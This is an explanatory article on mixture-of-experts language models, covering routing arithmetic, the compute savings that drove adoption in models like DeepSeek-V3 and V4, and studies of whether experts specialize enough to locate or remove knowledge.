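# Mixture-of-experts models: adopted to save compute, not to make knowledge easy to locate

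## How a mixture-of-experts layer works and why it looked easy to interpret

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any given input. The idea dates from the early 1990s. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form, a layer with up to thousands of experts in which a small learned function picks a handful at each position in a text. The aim was to increase the network's capacity. A network with more parameters can absorb more from its training data but normally takes more computation to run, and skipping most of the experts reduces that extra computation. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), MoE designs have since become the dominant choice for scaling up language models.

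The safety interest was a by-product. If a model is already divided into experts, and each expert handles its own sort of text, perhaps someone could find the expert that holds knowledge of, say, virology, and read it or delete it. Whether that can work depends on what the experts do and how training shapes them.

### The layer that experts replace

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token called the hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the hidden state passes through a stack of blocks. The first half of each block, attention, brings in information from other tokens. The second half, the feed-forward layer, processes each token's hidden state separately. Each half adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state at the end of the stack is a running sum of every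 block's contribution.

The feed-forward layer itself is short enough to write on one line. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the plain version:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 \cdot x)$$

Here x is the hidden state, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned numbers. Multiplying by W₁ turns the hidden state into a longer list, typically four times as long. ReLU sets every negative entry in that list to zero. Multiplying by W₂ brings the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron.

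People who look for a model's factual knowledge tend to look in its feed-forward layers, partly because *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that each neuron there works like an entry in a lookup table. On this view, the neuron's incoming weights form a key that matches some pattern in the preceding text, and its outgoing weights form a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. For example, a neuron whose key matched sentences about the capital of France would make the model more likely to predict "Paris".

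A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and a concept is often spread over dozens of neurons, so a fact can't be located simply by finding its neuron. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. In a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, an investigator has no obvious place to start looking.

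### What changes in an MoE layer

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several side by side, called experts, and puts a router in front of them. Attention is unchanged. The router is usually a table of learned numbers that is multiplied by the token's hidden state to give one score per expert. In effect, each expert has a learned direction, and its score measures how well the hidden state lines up with that direction.

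A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Under top-k routing only the k highest-scoring experts run. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what they produce:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

T is the set of chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its weight.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the router gives one token the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1.

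| Expert | Score | Softmax over all four | Weight after top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | does not run |
| D | −1 | 0.03 | does not run |

A and B together have 0.88 of the softmax weight, so the layer divides each share by 0.88 to make them add up to one. This gives weights of about 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. If A outputs (1, 0) and B outputs (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2), or about (0.73, 0.54). The block adds this to the hidden state. C and D use no computation for this token, though they still take up memory.

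Models differ in how they weight the selected experts. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that discards the scores of unselected experts before the softmax, which gives the same 0.73 and 0.27. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes one that keeps the original softmax values, so A and B would have weights of 0.64 and 0.24 in the sum.

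Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts each, and two experts per layer process each token. It stores 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for one token. The routers select experts separately for every token at every layer, so a token's route consists of 32 selections, each from 28 possible pairs. Expert 3 in one layer is unrelated to expert 3 in the next, so there may be no single "biology expert" to find. If a model's knowledge of biology is stored in experts at all, it could be in differently numbered experts in each layer.

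DeepSeekMoE also has shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. The layer adds their outputs, unweighted, to the weighted outputs of the routed experts. Dai and colleagues included shared experts because tokens sent to different experts often need the same knowledge, which several routed experts would otherwise each learn separately.

In a standard MoE model, training adjusts the router and the experts together so that the model predicts text better, and no engineer assigns subjects to the experts. Developers usually add load balancing, which spreads tokens evenly, because Shazeer and colleagues found that the router otherwise keeps choosing the same few experts, which then learn faster and receive even more tokens. The name "expert" is therefore slightly misleading, since it was chosen before anyone had looked at what these components learn.

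### Three properties behind the word "specialization"

Researchers often say that experts specialize. The word covers at least three properties, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Selective use means that the router sends an expert mostly one kind of input. This is the easiest property to check. Counting the tokens an expert receives gives a rough answer, and measuring the expert's output as well gives a better one. Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert may output something close to zero, so they rank examples by the size of the expert's weighted output, not by selection alone.

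An expert has a nameable function if a person can say in words what it does. Shazeer and colleagues found such experts in a model that translated English into French. One of its 2,048 encoder experts responded to the article "a" in phrases such as "plays a critical" and "plays a central". Herbst and colleagues give another example, an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Both functions are operations on text, not school subjects.

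Clean removal means that deleting an expert takes away one body of knowledge and little else. *DeepSeekMoE* comes close to this idea when it defines specialization as each expert acquiring "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". Deleting an expert does little other damage if its knowledge is focused, and removes that knowledge from the model if no other expert holds it.

Even if an expert mostly processes one kind of text, deleting it may not cleanly remove the model's ability to handle that text. Suppose a layer sends each token to one expert, and a test text has 10,000 tokens, 1,000 of them Spanish. Expert A processes 500 tokens, 400 of them Spanish, so it looks like the Spanish expert on a usage chart. If A is deleted, the experts that processed the other 600 Spanish tokens still work. But A also processed 100 tokens of something else, perhaps chemical names, and those lose whatever A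 contributed. The model therefore keeps much of its Spanish and gets worse at chemistry.

Dai and colleagues call the two underlying problems knowledge hybridity and knowledge redundancy. Hybridity means that one expert stores very different kinds of knowledge, which they expect when a layer has only 8 or 16 experts to cover everything. Redundancy means that several experts store the same knowledge.

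After the deletion, other experts process the 400 Spanish tokens that A used to process. In the four-expert layer from the table, deleting A leaves the scores 1, 0 and −1, so B and C now run, again with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The token still gets a full-strength output. If B had learned some of what A had learned, the deletion may have little visible effect. Attention, any shared experts and all the other layers also remain, and any of them may hold some knowledge of Spanish.

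In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out that an expert in a trained model that fires often on Spanish text will still have many other roles, and that Spanish will be a small part of its work over a broader range of text. One expert they describe responds both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

Labeling an expert also doesn't guarantee that it can be removed cleanly. Herbst and colleagues produce their labels by showing a language model the 20 passages on which an expert has its largest effect, so the label can easily miss what the expert does on other text. They acknowledge that a short description may hide interactions between experts, and they recommend checking labels with ablations, in which the expert is switched off to see what stops working.

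An auditor who wants to understand why a model gave an answer needs experts with nameable functions. A developer who wants to ship a model without detailed knowledge of how to enhance a pathogen needs clean removal, but doesn't need to name what any single expert does. The developer has several options. Data filtering leaves the chosen material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Unlearning changes a trained model's parameters so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. Excision deletes chosen experts or modules before anyone uses or releases the model.

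Excision is attractive because the developer could keep the full model for vetted users and release the reduced one without training twice. But it requires knowledge localization, meaning that the knowledge sits only in known parameters, and modularity, meaning that the remaining experts work without the deleted ones.

### The hope, and an early objection

At the turn of 2023, a user of LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked whether MoE transformers are more interpretable than dense ones. The user expected them to be much more interpretable and gave two reasons.

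One reason a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer looked easy to interpret was the size of its experts. The complexity of a connected system grows faster than the number of its units, probably at least with the square. If it grows with the square, a network of 1,000 units has a complexity of 1,000,000 on some scale, while five separate networks of 200 units have 40,000 each, or 200,000 in total. The user granted that an MoE model seemed to need at least ten times as many parameters as a dense model of similar ability, but still expected the experts combined to be simpler than the dense model.

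MoE models also looked easy to interpret because the architecture forces experts to specialize, so knowing which expert a neuron belongs to gives a strong hint about what the neuron does. If MoE models could match dense ones in ability and were much easier to interpret, people worried about AI risk might want to promote them.

The argument from size did not hold up well. Another participant noted that MoE models of the time had perhaps 10 to 100 experts, each with hundreds or thousands of neurons, and that nobody could yet interpret even a small language model such as GPT-2 small. Splitting a very large network into a hundred parts helps little if each part is still too hard to interpret. The argument also treats the experts as separate systems, when they all read from and write to the same hidden state. The participant found the argument from specialization more convincing, provided that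 the experts were divided much as a human would divide them.

Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, challenged that proviso. People would like experts to divide the work in ways a human can follow, she wrote, but "Adam only cares about what you actually write down in the loss function." Adam is a standard training algorithm, and the loss is the quantity it is used to minimize. For an ordinary MoE model, the loss contains prediction error and, usually, a load-balancing term. Nothing in it rewards a split into biology, law and poetry over any other split that predicts text equally well.

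She also proposed testing arguments of this kind by asking whether the same reasoning would justify something known to be false. Attention in a transformer is already divided into parallel parts, called heads. If dividing a layer into parts made it easy to interpret, the heads should be easy to interpret too, but in her judgement researchers who tried to interpret them had largely failed. Anyone who argues that MoE models are easier to interpret therefore has to explain what experts have that heads lack.

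The user then narrowed the claim, saying that for some tasks it might be enough to see which expert is active when and where. Biderman replied that people had hoped for the same from attention heads.

The one real difference is that every attention head runs on every token, whereas the router leaves out most experts, so an MoE model produces a discrete record of which parts it used at each step. Dense models produce no such record. It is evidence only of selective use, though, and selective use doesn't imply clean removal, as the Spanish example shows. The argument from the loss establishes only that nothing makes experts follow human categories. They still might, since a split that people recognize could also be good for prediction, so we have to examine the experts to find out.

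A more careful version of this hope remained after the exchange. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that MoE networks show less superposition than dense ones with equal active and total parameters, and that individual experts represent features more cleanly. But the experiments used toy networks and, as Lasy and colleagues observe, measured the experts' weights, not the routing. An expert could store each of its features cleanly even if those features had nothing in common.

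*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) redesigns the model to make its experts easier to interpret instead of relying on ordinary training, an approach that Biderman's objection does not rule out. MoE-X, its model, routes inputs to experts based on how sparse each expert's activations are likely to be, on the theory that a wide layer with few active neurons is easier to interpret. The paper reports that MoE-X matched or beat dense transformers on chess and language tasks.

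## Why developers adopted it: more parameters for the same compute

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 with enough documentation to work out how much compute its MoE design saves. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Of its 61 layers, 58 are MoE layers, each with 256 routed experts and one shared expert. In each MoE layer, the router picks eight of the 256 routed experts for each token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the full training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips.

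### The arithmetic of the saving

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. Running the model takes about two of the six (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives:

$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

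A dense model with 671 billion parameters would use all of them on every token, so training it on the same text would take about 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 18 times as many as with 37 billion active parameters. At the same speed per GPU, it would need around 50 million GPU hours. These figures are rough because the rule leaves out part of the computation for attention.

Almost all of the parameters that DeepSeek-V3 skips are in its experts. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts the model's parameters layer by layer and finds that experts make up about 11.3 billion of the 11.5 billion in each MoE layer. Across the 58 MoE layers, experts total roughly 656 billion parameters, or 98% of the model. Each expert has only about 44 million parameters, but there are 14,848 routed experts.

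For each token, the routers select experts totaling about 20 billion parameters. The other 17 billion or so active parameters (attention, the shared experts, three dense layers and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back) are used whatever the routers choose. Someone trying to delete knowledge by deleting routed experts could therefore reach nearly all of the model's parameters, but would leave these 17 billion untouched. Many complete dense models have fewer parameters than that and still know plenty of facts.

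### Whether the cheaper model is as good

The factor of 18 compares compute, not quality. A dense model with 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text, might well be better than DeepSeek-V3, so it is fairer to compare how much compute each design needs to reach the same quality.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, made that comparison at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach some level of prediction error, divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same level:

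$$EL = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}}$$

A leverage of 2 means that an MoE model matches a dense model's performance with half the compute. Researchers searched for good training settings for each design, then trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to find out what raises leverage.

In one set of runs, the researchers kept the number and size of the active experts fixed and enlarged the pool that the router could choose from, up to 256 experts. Compute per token stayed the same. Prediction error fell as the pool grew, and the sparsest models, with 0.8% of experts active, had the lowest error at every compute budget. In another set, the researchers divided the experts into smaller ones, increasing their number from 64 to 512 while keeping total size and compute constant. Error fell at first and then rose again. It was lowest when each expert's inner layer was about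 a sixth to a quarter the size of the hidden state. In DeepSeek-V3, the ratio is slightly higher, at two sevenths.

These results matter for knowledge localization because a small expert has less room for unrelated material. Using many small experts saves compute, but in these experiments the savings stopped growing at a few hundred experts per layer. Tian and colleagues also found that including a shared expert was usually best, and that one was enough for large training runs.

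They then tested their predictions on two larger models, both trained on the same one trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta, the MoE model, has 384 routed experts per layer and uses 12 of them plus one shared expert.

| | Dense model | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 6.1 billion | 17.5 billion |
| Active parameters | 6.1 billion | 0.85 billion |
| Average over all benchmarks | 44.0 | 45.5 |
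| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| HumanEval-Plus (coding) | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 48.0 | 35.7 |

The final prediction errors differed by less than 0.01, so the MoE model got about the same result with a seventh of the compute. Its lead on the benchmark average is less impressive than it looks, since HumanEval-Plus alone accounts for nearly a third of it. The dense model scored 12 points higher on BBH, a large gap for two models that are supposed to be equivalent. But I wouldn't take that as proof that MoE models reason badly, because Ling-mini-beta scored almost six points higher on Multi-LogiEval, another test of reasoning.

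DeepSeek-V3 activates nearly the same proportion of its experts as Ling-mini-beta, 3.5% against 3.4%. If the sevenfold leverage carried over, DeepSeek-V3 would match a dense model of about 260 billion parameters, well short of its own total of 671 billion. This is a loose extrapolation, since training DeepSeek-V3 took more than 600 times as much compute as training Ling-mini-beta.

Researchers disagree about what happens to the advantage as models grow. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it fades beyond a certain size, but Tian and colleagues later found that it increased with the training budget. Tian and colleagues attribute the earlier result to its fixed dataset. For a given amount of compute, an MoE model does best with more text and less compute per token than a dense model, so training both on the same text would leave the MoE model undertrained. By their fitted formulas,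 the ideal amount of text for 10²⁰ operations is about 22 billion tokens for a dense model and about 34 billion for an MoE model.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites further evidence that MoE models match or beat dense ones at similar or lower active compute, including work on models beyond 50 billion parameters. But it also describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constant in a scaling law, not the exponent, so a sevenfold saving would stay sevenfold however much compute was used. The experiments that found a growing advantage used at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3 took, so they can't show whether the advantage keeps growing for the largest models. Even a constant sevenfold saving would be reason enough to adopt the design.

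### The reasons developers gave

Saving compute was the stated motive from the start. Shazeer and colleagues described their 2017 layer as a way of "dramatically increasing model capacity without a proportional increase in computation". In 2021 Google researchers introduced the Switch Transformer, which simplified the router by sending each token to a single expert. They said the model had an enormous number of parameters at "a constant computational cost". Jiang and colleagues wrote that Mixtral's design adds parameters "while controlling cost and latency".

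None of these reasons concerns where a model stores its knowledge. Jiang and colleagues examined how Mixtral routed text on different subjects, but only after training it.

### What the saving costs

An expert that isn't used for one token may be needed for the next, so the whole model has to stay in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 1,250 GB, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*. A GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold about a sixteenth of that. Ling-mini-beta, a smaller model, also needs less compute but more memory, with a seventh of the dense model's compute and almost three times its parameters.

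Tian and colleagues counted only arithmetic operations, which they acknowledge leaves out hardware and other real-world costs. The extra memory that MoE models need doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit, though. Tian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ludziejewski and colleagues, which found that MoE models can outperform dense ones even when memory or total parameters are limited.

Because the experts don't fit on one GPU, developers spread them over many, and the hidden states have to be sent to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. In DeepSeek-V3's training, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek ran the two at the same time. It also limited each token to experts on at most four nodes (a node is a group of GPUs in one machine). The node an expert was on could therefore affect whether a token reached it.

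Serving the model also takes many GPUs, and the smallest unit that DeepSeek describes for generating text has 320. One reason is that a GPU is efficient when it applies the same parameters to many tokens at once. If 256 tokens arrive together and each goes to eight of 256 experts, an expert receives only eight tokens on average, whereas a dense layer would process all 256 tokens with the same parameters. An MoE service therefore needs many simultaneous requests to use its GPUs efficiently. The cost of the hardware also gives developers a commercial reason to want a model that works with only some of its experts loaded.

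Training can also cause routing collapse, a runaway process in which the router keeps favoring a few experts. DeepSeek guards against this mainly by adding a bias to each expert's score. During training, the bias is lowered for overloaded experts and raised for underused ones. In the earlier example, experts A, B, C and D in one layer scored 2, 1, 0 and −1. If C has been underused and its bias has risen to 1.2, the router picks A and C, even though the hidden state lines up better with B. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the original scores still determine how much each one contributes.

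### How far adoption has gone

DeepSeek went further in the same direction with its next generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger of which, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The last column below uses the same rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
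|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro stores well over twice as many parameters as V3 but uses only a third more for each token. To limit the memory this takes, DeepSeek stores the routed experts' parameters in four bits each. If every parameter were stored in four bits, the model would occupy about 800 GB, less than V3 does at 16 bits.

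Comparing the two V4 models hints at what the extra parameters do. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash does worse on tests of knowledge, which it attributes to the model's smaller size, but reaches similar results on reasoning when it has more time to think. That fits the idea that how many facts a model knows depends on its total parameters, most of which are in experts. The evidence is weak, however, because V4-Flash also has fewer active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, in DeepSeek's own tests, the newer model has world knowledge comparable to V4-Pro's, although it is listed with 8 or 16 billion active parameters and V4-Pro with 49 billion. DeepSeek trained the newer model on more diverse data, so size is not the only factor.

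Two other choices in V4 show how little the design depends on experts having recognizable subjects. In the first few layers, DeepSeek replaced the learned router with a hash function, a fixed formula that assigns experts based on the token's ID number. In those layers, the token "virus" goes to the same experts whether the text is about influenza or computer security. During post-training, DeepSeek also trained separate models for mathematics, coding and other areas. It calls these experts too, though each is a complete model. It then trained a single model, the final product, to imitate them all.

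Other developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have made the same basic choice. The names of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B give their parameter counts in billions, with the total first and the active count after the "A". Nvidia's Nemotron family and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 use a variant that compresses the hidden state before the experts process it and expands the result afterwards.

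It is harder to tell which closed models use MoE. Google has stated that Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Gemini 2.5 models use a sparse MoE design, but it hasn't published their parameter counts. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its technical report, and the popular claim that GPT-4 is an MoE model rests on leaks and inference. OpenAI did disclose the design of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight MoE model from 2025 with about 117 billion total and 5 billion active parameters. This shows that OpenAI builds MoE models, but not that any particular closed model is one. Low prices and fast responses don't prove it either, since a small dense model could also be cheap and fast to run.

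### Why developers check for specialization

Developers have reasons to look at what their experts are doing. For example, DeepSeek tracks which experts are busiest when serving V3 so it can put extra copies of them on other GPUs. Its report calls these copies "redundant experts", a term unrelated to the knowledge redundancy that Dai and colleagues worried about. The report also compares how heavily text from different domains uses each expert under different balancing methods, and gives the models' prediction error.

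The other reason is to avoid storing the same knowledge in more than one expert. Dai and colleagues tested for this redundancy in DeepSeekMoE, the design that V3 and V4 inherited. For each token, they blocked some of the experts that the router scored highest, made it choose from the rest, and measured how much prediction got worse. DeepSeekMoE's predictions worsened more than those of a conventional MoE model, which they took as a sign that its experts were harder to replace and therefore less redundant.

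That is a good result for a developer who wants value from every parameter, but it is less informative for someone who wants to remove a subject. The blocked experts changed from token to token, so the test did not show whether deleting a fixed set of experts would remove one body of knowledge and leave the others intact. A model could do very well on this test even if every expert held an irreplaceable mixture of chemistry, Spanish and punctuation.

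## What the experts in standard models respond to

The blocking test on DeepSeekMoE measured how hard its experts are to replace, not what kind of text each one handles. Other researchers have studied that directly in models trained only to predict text well. Some found that experts respond to individual words, others that they respond to subjects, and others that the same few experts handle everything. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured this.

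### Comparing the experts that different subjects use

In an early study of Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues (2024) counted how many tokens each expert received in the first, middle and last layers. They used text from several collections, including scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The counts were nearly the same for every collection except a set of artificial mathematics problems, which differed slightly. They did find some syntactic patterns. For example, the router often sent all the tokens of a word such as "Question" to one expert, and it routed indentation in code consistently.

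In the same year, Xue and colleagues reported that the router in OpenMoE, a family of open models, tended to send a given token to the same experts whatever text surrounded it, and that it settled on these assignments early in training. On this account, "bank" would usually go to the same experts in a text about rivers as in one about loans. These two studies are the main source of the common view that experts respond to tokens and syntax.

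By contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues found that some experts in OLMoE received far more of the tokens in scientific papers or computer code than an even split would give them. OLMoE is an open model with 64 experts per layer, eight of which process each token.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that specialization by subject is much rarer than people believe. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite (a small DeepSeek model with 64 routed experts per layer) and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 experts per layer) on MMLU, whose 57 academic subjects they sorted into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they averaged the weight that the router gave each expert and listed the top six or eight, depending on how many the model uses per token. They then compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on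 at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average score was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78, so a typical pair of domains in OLMoE shares seven or eight of its top eight experts. Two lists drawn at random from 64 experts would share one on average and score about 0.07.

Wang and colleagues used these lists to identify what they call a standing committee in each layer, a group of one to five experts that rank high in nearly every domain. In most layers, the committee receives less than half of the routing weight, according to their layer-by-layer figures, although they write that it consistently receives most of it. Its share ranges from 14.5% to 44% in OLMoE, and it exceeds half in only 10 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 26 MoE layers and 5 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48.

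They also measured how unevenly the router spreads its weight, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every expert gets the same share and approaches 1 if one expert gets everything. The averages were 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer that always used the same eight of its 64 experts equally would already score 1 − 8/64, or 0.875, and one that did so with eight of 128 would score 0.94. The Gini scores therefore add little to the evidence from the overlap between the lists, and they are weak evidence that a larger pool makes a few experts more dominant.

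A more serious problem is that, by default, Wang and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt. In a multiple-choice test, that token may well be the same in every subject, and it comes just as the model is about to pick an answer. The lists could overlap heavily even if different experts had processed the biology and law questions up to that point.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the pattern depends on exam questions by running DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 passages of web text in ten languages. They again found small committees, with 12% to 66% of the routing weight. But they grouped these passages by language, not subject, and in the 14 layers they report, only eight of the 28 members of the web-text committees are also on the same layer's committee for exam questions. It seems safe to say that a few experts are prominent for any one kind of text, but the evidence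 that they are the same experts for every kind is much weaker.

### Looking for a mathematics expert

Do, Le and Tran (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, which tested ten models with 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters. They tried to find a subject's experts and make the model rely on them more, rather than comparing routing across subjects.

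They first estimated how much each token in a set of questions affects the model's prediction error. Tokens with a large effect count as domain-specific and the rest as common. Each expert e then gets a score for domain D:

$$g(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\big[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\big]$$

An expert's score for a domain is how often it runs on text from that domain, multiplied by the difference between the share of those tokens that are domain-specific and the share that are common. An expert that runs on 20% of mathematics tokens, of which 70% are domain-specific and 30% common, scores 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 0.08.

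For each model, Do and colleagues took the expert with the highest score in mathematics and tripled its routing weight. All ten models improved by 3% to 45% on a sample of mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers concluded that every model has at least one mathematics expert.

The score for one subject ignores all the others, so a high score doesn't show that an expert specializes in that subject. An expert that processed the important words in every field could be identified as the mathematics expert, the biology expert and the law expert at once. Do and colleagues also don't report what happens when they boost a randomly chosen expert, so the gains might have little to do with which expert they picked.

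Some of their other results suggest that too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from 50.2% to 79.2% on chemistry when they boosted its chemistry experts. But an existing method that boosts experts associated with reasoning in general, with no reference to chemistry, reached 78.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 79.8%. The chemistry knowledge was evidently already in the model but wasn't showing up in its answers. In a test of the smaller gpt-oss-20b on biology, multiplying the chosen experts' weights by five raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%. Cutting those weights to a tenth should have lowered accuracy if these were the model's biology experts, but it also raised it slightly, to 77.0%.

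### Describing one expert at a time

Both of these studies started from school subjects and looked for matching experts. Herbst and colleagues instead started from an expert and asked what it does.

They had some reason to think that an expert might do one describable thing. In 12 models, they checked how well a single neuron's activity identified each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a programming language. One neuron was often enough in an MoE model, whereas dense models usually needed several. OLMoE did better than a dense model from the same family with about seven times as many active parameters. Models that use a smaller fraction of their experts per token did best, ahead of Mixtral, which uses a quarter.

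However, the comparison favors MoE models. For each concept, the researchers kept the best result from any layer and, in MoE models, from any expert. This gave them 1,024 experts to choose from in OLMoE, but only one feed-forward network per layer in a dense model. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it.

They then labeled every expert in 14 layers, eight from OLMoE and three each from Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. To check a label, they gave a second language model 20 passages, ten in which the expert was highly active and ten in which other experts were, and asked which ones fitted. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that are right (precision) with the share of right passages that get flagged (recall):

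$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Most experts scored above 0.8. Apart from the expert that closes LaTeX brackets, the labelled experts include one in OLMoE's first layer that completes chemical names from fragments such as "-amine", and one in ERNIE that responds to "and" and "or". Another OLMoE expert works mainly on patents and legal documents, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B deals with the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are fine-grained task experts rather than broad subject specialists or simple token processors. The patent and Iran experts do look like subject specialists, but their subjects are far narrower than school subjects.

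They also looked for this pattern without using labels. They grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters, which they took as evidence that experts do narrow tasks. But finer groupings tend to produce larger differences whatever the experts do. Suppose an expert promotes words about bees twice as often as average and never promotes words about ants. It looks specialized if each insect has its own cluster, but it may look average if both fall into one cluster for insects.

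Lasy and colleagues don't think each expert handles a single task. Their method, RouterInterp, uses a sparse autoencoder, which is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. Each feature tends to respond to something recognizable, such as a type of punctuation or a medical topic.

To find the features that an expert responds to, the researchers measure how close the expert is to being selected. This margin is the expert's score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts. In the earlier four-expert example, where k is 2, C scored 0 and the second-highest score among the other experts was 1. C's margin is −1, so its score would have to rise by more than 1 for it to run. The researchers estimate how much each feature raises an expert's margin and keep the features that raise it most on tokens the expert receives.

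They grouped descriptions of these features into about 50 clusters by meaning. They argue that if each expert had a single subject, its 20 most important features should all fall into one cluster. On average, the 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responds to both medical conditions and electronic components.

Requiring all of an expert's features to fall in one cluster is too strict a test of whether it covers a single subject, since even a perfect medicine expert might have features for anatomy, drugs and hospitals in separate clusters. Twenty features assigned at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters, so real experts are more coherent than a random collection, but they are still far from covering one subject each.

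### Subject matter inside mixed experts

If an expert does several unrelated things, some of its neurons might serve medicine and others might serve programming. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested this in six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and scored each neuron's importance by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

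$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p_t\, a_t\big)^2}$$

Here aₜ is the neuron's activation on token t, pₜ is the router's weight for its expert, and ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's outgoing weights. A neuron contributes nothing when the router does not select its expert.

For each kind of text, they selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer, then repeated the selection with different documents of the same kind. The two selections shared 58% to 74% of their neurons. Selections for different kinds of text shared only 15% to 24%, still more than the 6.25% expected by chance.

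Medical texts rely on the same neurons within an expert, as well as on some of the same experts. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much the neurons would overlap if each expert contributed the same number of neurons but those neurons were random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher.

The experts are mixed, but unevenly. Between 28% and 40% of the neurons selected for a domain belong to that domain alone. A minority of experts, 13% to 23% on average, hold 66% to 83% of these exclusive neurons. These experts also tend to receive more tokens from that domain. In most of the models, the share of tokens routed to them is 14 to 26 percentage points higher for that domain than for other domains. In the oldest model, Qwen1.5-MoE, the difference is under four points.

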